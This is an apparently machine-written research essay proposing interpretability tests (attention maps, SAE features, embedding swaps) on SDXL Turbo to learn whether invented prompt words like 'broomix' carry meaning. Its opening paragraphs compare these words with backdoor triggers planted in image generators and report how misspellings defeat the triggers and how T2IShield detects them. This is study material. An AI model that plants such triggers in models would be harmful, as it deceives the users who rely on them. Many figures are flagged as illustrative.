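Many triggers override the rest of the prompt because someone trained the model to respond that way. Nobody trained a model to respond to "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", and the bugs it produced disappeared when Hilton added "3D render" to the prompt. An invented word with a weak meaning would probably leave the other words' maps distinct, so a negative result from T2IShield wouldn't count against the vocabulary claim. A positive result wouldn't establish a meaning either, because the maps might also be alike when the model ignores most of the prompt and produces a default image.

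A planted link can also depend on exact spelling. Chew and colleagues found that "beautful car", with a letter missing, produced a normal car. Small changes to the prompt reduced the success rate from 100 per cent to zero for Textual Inversion and text-encoder triggers, and to about 30 per cent for U-Net triggers. If an invented word gets its meaning from its pieces, a misspelling that leaves the important pieces intact should keep much of that meaning.

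Harmless planted words are a better standard for comparison, especially words only weakly linked to their meaning. *AttnDreamBooth* trained a word's vector for 60 steps in its first stage and got a coarse attention map, while Gal and colleagues used 5,000 steps. A researcher could teach Stable Diffusion a word for a bird, save its vector at several points between 60 and 5,000 steps, and count how often each version produces the bird. Running the heat maps, SAEs and steering tests on every version would show how strong the link between word and bird must be before each tool detects it. The planted word should also span several tokens, as "beautiful car" does, because a tool that works on a single learned vector might miss a meaning spread over the pieces of "apoploe".

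## Testing an invented word from the inside

A search in December 2026 found no published study that traces an invented word through the attention maps or SAE features of an image generator. Fraser scored 354 strings by their images alone, and Matsuhira and colleagues also judged their mixtures by the images. Alper and Averbuch-Elor looked no deeper into the model than the text embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues' method for isolating a token's content would suit invented words, but their study left out rare words and misspellings.

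*Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (2025) comes closest to such a trace. It tested whether CLIP links invented words to round or jagged shapes, as people do. One version of CLIP preferred round shapes whatever the word. Another could tell the shapes apart when given English adjectives, but performed at chance with invented words. The researchers also inspected several attention patterns, which mostly fell on the centres of shapes or the background instead of the edges. But CLIP only matches pictures with text, so this isn't a trace through an image generator. The result also seems to conflict with the sound effect that Alper and Averbuch-Elor found in CLIP. An effect that appears on average over hundreds of words may be too weak to determine what any single word does.

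The missing study would be fairly easy to run on SDXL Turbo. The example below tests "broomix", and its sample sizes, counts and scores are illustrative unless credited to a study.

### Four explanations to separate

Suppose SDXL Turbo keeps drawing cartoon wizards for "a broomix". There are four ways this could come about:

- The model has a stable word of its own, meaning that it has learned what "broomix" as a whole stands for.
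- The text encoder blends the associations of the word's pieces.
- The word's embedding happens to lie near that of an ordinary word, much as a misspelling would.
- "Broomix" only looks consistent because someone picked it out of many tries.

The word's perfect score could well be luck, because Fraser chose the word for that score. If 1 per cent of meaningless strings gave 16 matching images by luck (an illustrative rate), a search through 354 strings would find three or four of them on average, and at least one with a probability of 97 per cent. Generating new images would test for this, since a lucky run is unlikely to repeat. But a string whose embedding landed by accident in a region that produces wizards would keep producing them, so further tests would have to show whether the string's pieces or a neighbouring word put it there.

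### Tokens and comparison images

The researcher starts by running the tokenizer. The example assumes that it splits "broomix" into "broom" and "ix", but it could also split it into "broo" and "mix", and then brooms might have nothing to do with the picture. CLIP's token list has separate entries for the same letters at the end of a word and earlier in a word, so the "broom" in "broomix" is a different token from the word "broom" and has its own vector. To test that piece, the researcher has to pass its token number directly to the encoder. Typing "a broom" tests the ordinary word, which is also worth doing.

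Next come the images, say 200 for each of these prompts, using the same 200 seeds:

- "a broomix"
- each piece alone
- "a wizard", the ordinary word that best names the pictures
- 50 random strings with the same number of letters and tokens as "broomix"

People who haven't seen the prompts count the wizards. They also note the most common subject for each random string, because a string that gives teapots 150 times out of 200 is as consistent as one that gives wizards equally often. SDXL Turbo runs without classifier-free guidance by default, so guidance at generation time can't inflate the agreement among images.

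Fraser tested "broomix" only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and lists other models as future work. If SDXL Turbo draws something different every time, the test ends here. Suppose instead that 150 of the 200 images show a wizard. For the random strings, an average of 2 images per string show a wizard, and each string's most common subject appears in an average of 40 images.

The researcher should also rank, say, 5,000 ordinary nouns by how similar their text embeddings are to that of "broomix". If "wizard" is among the first few, the invented word may simply be its neighbour, but that explanation is much weaker if "wizard" comes seven-hundredth. The researcher should also generate 200 images from the top-ranked noun, since it might produce the same cartoon figure.

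### Attention without rescaling

For each image, the program adds up the attention that image positions give to the two tokens of "broomix", without scaling the result to its own maximum. It does the same for the random strings, for "wizard" and for a comma placed after the word. If "broomix" receives 0.012 of the total, random strings between 0.007 and 0.016, and the comma 0.004, then the image network gives "broomix" more weight than punctuation, but no more than random strings in the same position.

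Even a clearly higher figure would be weak evidence of meaning. Yi and colleagues replaced the end markers' keys in one prompt with those from another and found that the attention weights hardly changed, probably because the start marker receives so much of the total. A low figure wouldn't rule out a meaning either, since CLIP passes much of a word's content to the end markers. The program should record their attention too, though their total reflects the whole prompt, not only the invented word.

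### Overlap of active features

Surkov and colleagues compared the features active at neighbouring denoising steps by cosine similarity, and the same measure can compare two prompts:

overlap = (s_A · s_B) / (‖s_A‖ ‖s_B‖)

Here s_A and s_B list the average strength of every feature for each prompt. With three features, strengths of (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3) give 16 / (5 × 5) = 0.64. Both prompts should use the same seeds and a single denoising step, so the network starts from the same pure noise. Shared noise may raise the overlap for every pair, so the comparison needs unrelated prompts as a baseline.

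| Pair of prompts | Overlap (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| "a wizard" and "a sorcerer" | 0.80 |
| "an old man in a pointed hat" and "a wizard" | 0.65 |
| "a broomix" and "a wizard" | 0.62 |
| "a broom" and "a wizard" | 0.35 |
| Random strings and "a wizard" | 0.24 |
| Unrelated prompts | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.62 is far above the baseline, but a description that never mentions wizards scores as high (second row), because SAE features follow what the model is drawing, whatever words led to it. The overlap is therefore not good evidence that "broomix" means wizard.

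### Subtracting the shared features

The overlap could also be an artifact of the dictionary, if the shared features respond to wizards but don't help draw them. To check, the researcher uses 100 of the seeds to pick the features, say 12, that are most active for both "broomix" and "wizard". On the other 100 seeds, the program subtracts each of these features from every position at the strength it has there. As a control, it instead subtracts 12 random features that are equally active in the "broomix" images but not shared with "wizard", and repeats this with 20 different random sets.

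Suppose 75 of the 100 test images show a wizard before any subtraction, 20 do after subtracting the shared features, and 70 do on average after subtracting the random ones. The shared features then help to draw the wizard, and the drop isn't just the effect of removing any features at all. The same subtraction would probably remove the wizard from "an old man in a pointed hat". Like the overlap, this result is evidence about how SDXL Turbo draws wizards, but it doesn't explain why "broomix" produces one.

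### Swapping embeddings

To find out what the word contributes, the researcher has to change the text vectors and leave everything else alone. This works well for real words. Kaplan and colleagues took ambiguous words such as "crane", replaced their vectors with ones encoded for a chosen sense, and got that sense in 95 per cent of cases. In another example, the prompt "a businesswoman on a runway" produced a fashion runway. Replacing the vector at "runway" with one encoded without the rest of the sentence produced an airport runway, with the woman still in the picture.

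In SDXL Turbo, swapping only the vectors at the word's own positions would miss most of the relevant information. Kaplan and colleagues found that images made from the end marker alone matched the prompt nearly as often as images made from the full prompt. SDXL Turbo also has two text encoders and gives the image network a separate summary vector for the whole prompt. If the researcher replaces only the vectors at "broom" and "ix", information about the word may still reach the image network by any of these routes and produce the wizard.

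Swapping in the vectors from "a broom" for the word, everything after it and the summary gives exactly the images that typing "a broom" would give. Only the start marker and "a" come before the word in "a broomix", and their vectors are already the same in both prompts. Swapping in parts is more useful, for example by taking the word's positions from "a broom" and the end markers and summary from "a broomix", and then the other way round. If the wizard appears only when the end markers come from "a broomix", the image network gets the wizard from those markers.

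A swap can also supply vectors that no prompt would produce. The researcher encodes each piece separately, so that neither can affect the other, and averages the results position by position, as Matsuhira and colleagues did with pairs of nouns:

e_mix = ½ · e_broom + ½ · e_ix

This average should produce a wizard if the pieces' separate associations are enough, but not if the encoder has to process "broom" and "ix" together.

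| Text vectors given to the image network | Wizards in 200 images (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| "a broomix", unchanged | 150 |
| Everything from "broom" | 10 |
| Everything from "ix" | 25 |
| Average of "broom" and "ix" | 130 |
| Average of two pieces from random strings | 3 |

With these numbers, the blend would be the best explanation, because neither piece alone gives many wizards and their average gives nearly as many as the whole word. If the average had given 15, the encoder would have to be responding to the combination, which would fit either a learned word or a near neighbour.

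The researcher should try several weighted averages, because raising a noun's share from 0.3 to 0.5 in Matsuhira and colleagues' test more than doubled how often it appeared. People should also look at what the images contain besides wizards. At equal shares, 86 per cent of Matsuhira and colleagues' noun pairs produced at least two images of each noun, but only 62 per cent produced at least two images containing both. A blend might therefore produce some pictures of brooms and some of comic characters, but few that combine them.

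The encoder may also combine pieces in a way that a plain average can't imitate, so a failed average wouldn't rule out blending. Trying the test on real words would show how far to trust it. For a rare word that CLIP splits into pieces unrelated to its meaning, the average should fail while the whole word works. A planted word trained on two tokens would be a second check.

Feature overlap can't show whether a model learned an invented word or blends its pieces. Two versions of SDXL Turbo could draw identical wizards for "broomix", one because it learned the word and the other because it blends the pieces, and both could have an overlap of 0.62 with "wizard". Swapping in the averaged embedding would produce wizards only in the second version. The swap also avoids the circularity of comparing pictures that already look alike, because the seed and the image network stay the same and only the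 text vectors differ. It doesn't use an SAE's dictionary, so the result can't depend on which features the SAE learned.

### A second dictionary and new sentences

The overlap and the subtraction depend on the dictionary, so the researcher should repeat both with another one. Surkov and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes and with several limits on how many features can be active at once. Using two of these would show whether the result depends on those settings. An SAE trained from a new seed is the better check, because many features change from one seed to the next. The gap between "broomix" and the random strings should recur, even if the individual features do not.

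In the last step, the researcher puts the word into new sentences, such as "a broomix on a beach", "a 3D render of a broomix" and "a car next to a broomix". Ordinary words also produce their usual subject less often in such prompts, so the researcher measures how much larger the drop is for "broomix". If wizards fell from 98 to 90 per cent for "wizard" and from 75 to 30 per cent for "broomix", the invented word would be much less steady than the ordinary one. Repeating the averaged-embedding swap in a few of these sentences would show whether the blend fails in the same ones. For this swap, the researcher encodes the complete sentence once with each piece, so that the piece also influences the embeddings of the later words and end markers.

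### Predictions at each step

| Step | Word of the model's own | Blend of pieces | Near an ordinary word | Chance selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the tokens | Any split | Pieces with fitting associations | Any split, perhaps with pieces of the ordinary word | Any split |
| New images of the word | Same subject | Same subject, or a mixture of the pieces' subjects | The ordinary word's subject | No more consistent than random strings |
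| Images of each piece | Unrelated subjects | Parts of the word's subject | Unrelated subjects | No pattern |
| Rank of the ordinary word in the text encoder | Near the top only if the meanings match | Often lower, below words related to the pieces | At or near the top | As for random strings |
| Unscaled attention | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | As for random strings |
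| Feature overlap with the ordinary word | High if the pictures look alike | High if the pictures look alike | High | As for random strings |
| Subtract shared features | Subject disappears | Subject disappears | Subject disappears | No stable subject to remove |
| Subtract random features | Subject mostly stays | Subject mostly stays | Subject mostly stays | No stable subject to remove |
| Swap in one piece | Subject disappears | Only that piece's part remains | Subject disappears | No consistent change |
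| Swap in the average of the pieces | Subject disappears | Subject stays | Subject disappears | No consistent change |
| Second dictionary | Same gap from random strings | Same gap from random strings | Same gap from random strings | Still no gap |
| New sentences | As steady as an ordinary word | Less steady, and parts may drop out | Less steady than the ordinary word | No stable subject |

New images are enough to show whether the apparent effect came from chance selection. The images of the word's pieces and the two swaps then distinguish a blend from the other explanations. The attention, overlap and subtraction steps use the tools most directly, but they hardly help distinguish between the explanations that involve a real effect.

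The hardest distinction to make is between a word of the model's own and a near neighbour of a real word. If "broomix" ranks next to "wizard" in the text encoder but moves away from it in longer sentences, it is behaving like a misspelling. If it stays next to "wizard" in every sentence, it works as a synonym, and it no longer matters much whether training or accident put it there. The test covers all five parts of the vocabulary claim except the link to text that the model draws in its images.

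### DALL·E 2 and closed generators

Outsiders could never run the internal steps on DALL·E 2, because OpenAI kept the weights, and since the model was withdrawn, nobody outside the company can repeat the prompting steps either. Current closed generators still accept prompts. OpenAI offers its Images 2.6 models through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and an API, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here*. The API's new controls let users mark areas for editing and adjust a complexity setting, but they do not give access to text embeddings, attention weights or activations. Surkov and colleagues' dictionaries would not help, because they describe SDXL's activations.

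A positive result on SDXL Turbo would show that a text-to-image model can work in a certain way, but not that other models do. The result would be most likely to apply to DALL·E 2, which also used a CLIP text encoder. If SDXL Turbo drew birds for "Apoploe vesrreaitais", and also drew them from the average of the string's pieces, blending would become a more likely explanation for DALL·E 2's birds. But DALL·E 2 had an extra network between text and image, which could have changed the outcome. If SDXL Turbo drew no birds, there would be nothing to trace, and the test would provide almost no evidence about DALL·E 2.

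Even open models differ in ways that affect the test. Kaplan and colleagues found that SANA, whose encoder reads from left to right like CLIP's, doesn't concentrate a prompt's content in an end marker. When Yi and colleagues dropped the prompt for the last 30 of 50 denoising steps, the images' similarity to the originals was 0.986 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 but only 0.744 for PixArt-α. With a different sampling method and the prompt dropped for the same share of steps, PixArt-α scored 0.911. Researchers would therefore have to work out again for each model which positions to swap and which steps to watch.

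A more promising way to study a closed model is to turn an internal finding into a prediction about its images. Kaplan and colleagues, who had traced wrong word senses in FLUX to the text encoder, did this with Nano-Banana, an image model from Google. They wrote pairs of prompts, one misleading and one neutral, such as bats above a baseball stadium and bats above a football stadium. They counted leakage when only the neutral prompt gave the intended sense, which happened for 26 per cent of 110 prompts. The rate was 42 per cent when the ambiguous word came after the misleading one.

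One would expect this order effect from an encoder that processes text from left to right. In FLUX, whose main encoder processes text in both directions, information flowed forwards and backwards about equally often. Still, the difference in Nano-Banana could have other causes, such as the wording of the prompts, and Kaplan and colleagues go too far when they call leakage a general property of current systems based on one closed model. Their comparison with FLUX, where the rates were 79 and 94 per cent, also needs care because they built the set from prompts that had produced the wrong sense, which favours high rates in the models used to build it.

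The same approach would work for "broomix". If SDXL Turbo blends the pieces of the word, variants such as "broomax" and "gloomix" should each keep part of the picture, and a researcher could test whether a closed model shows the same pattern. If it doesn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because the closed model may split the strings differently. If it does, the pattern might still not come from the image network. Some services have a language model rewrite the prompt first, and it could turn "broomix" into a description of a comic wizard in ordinary words.

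The researcher should save every image and record the model's version, since closed models can be withdrawn quickly. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* recommended two replacements for DALL·E. OpenAI later scheduled one of them, gpt-image-1-mini, to shut down on 1 December 2026.
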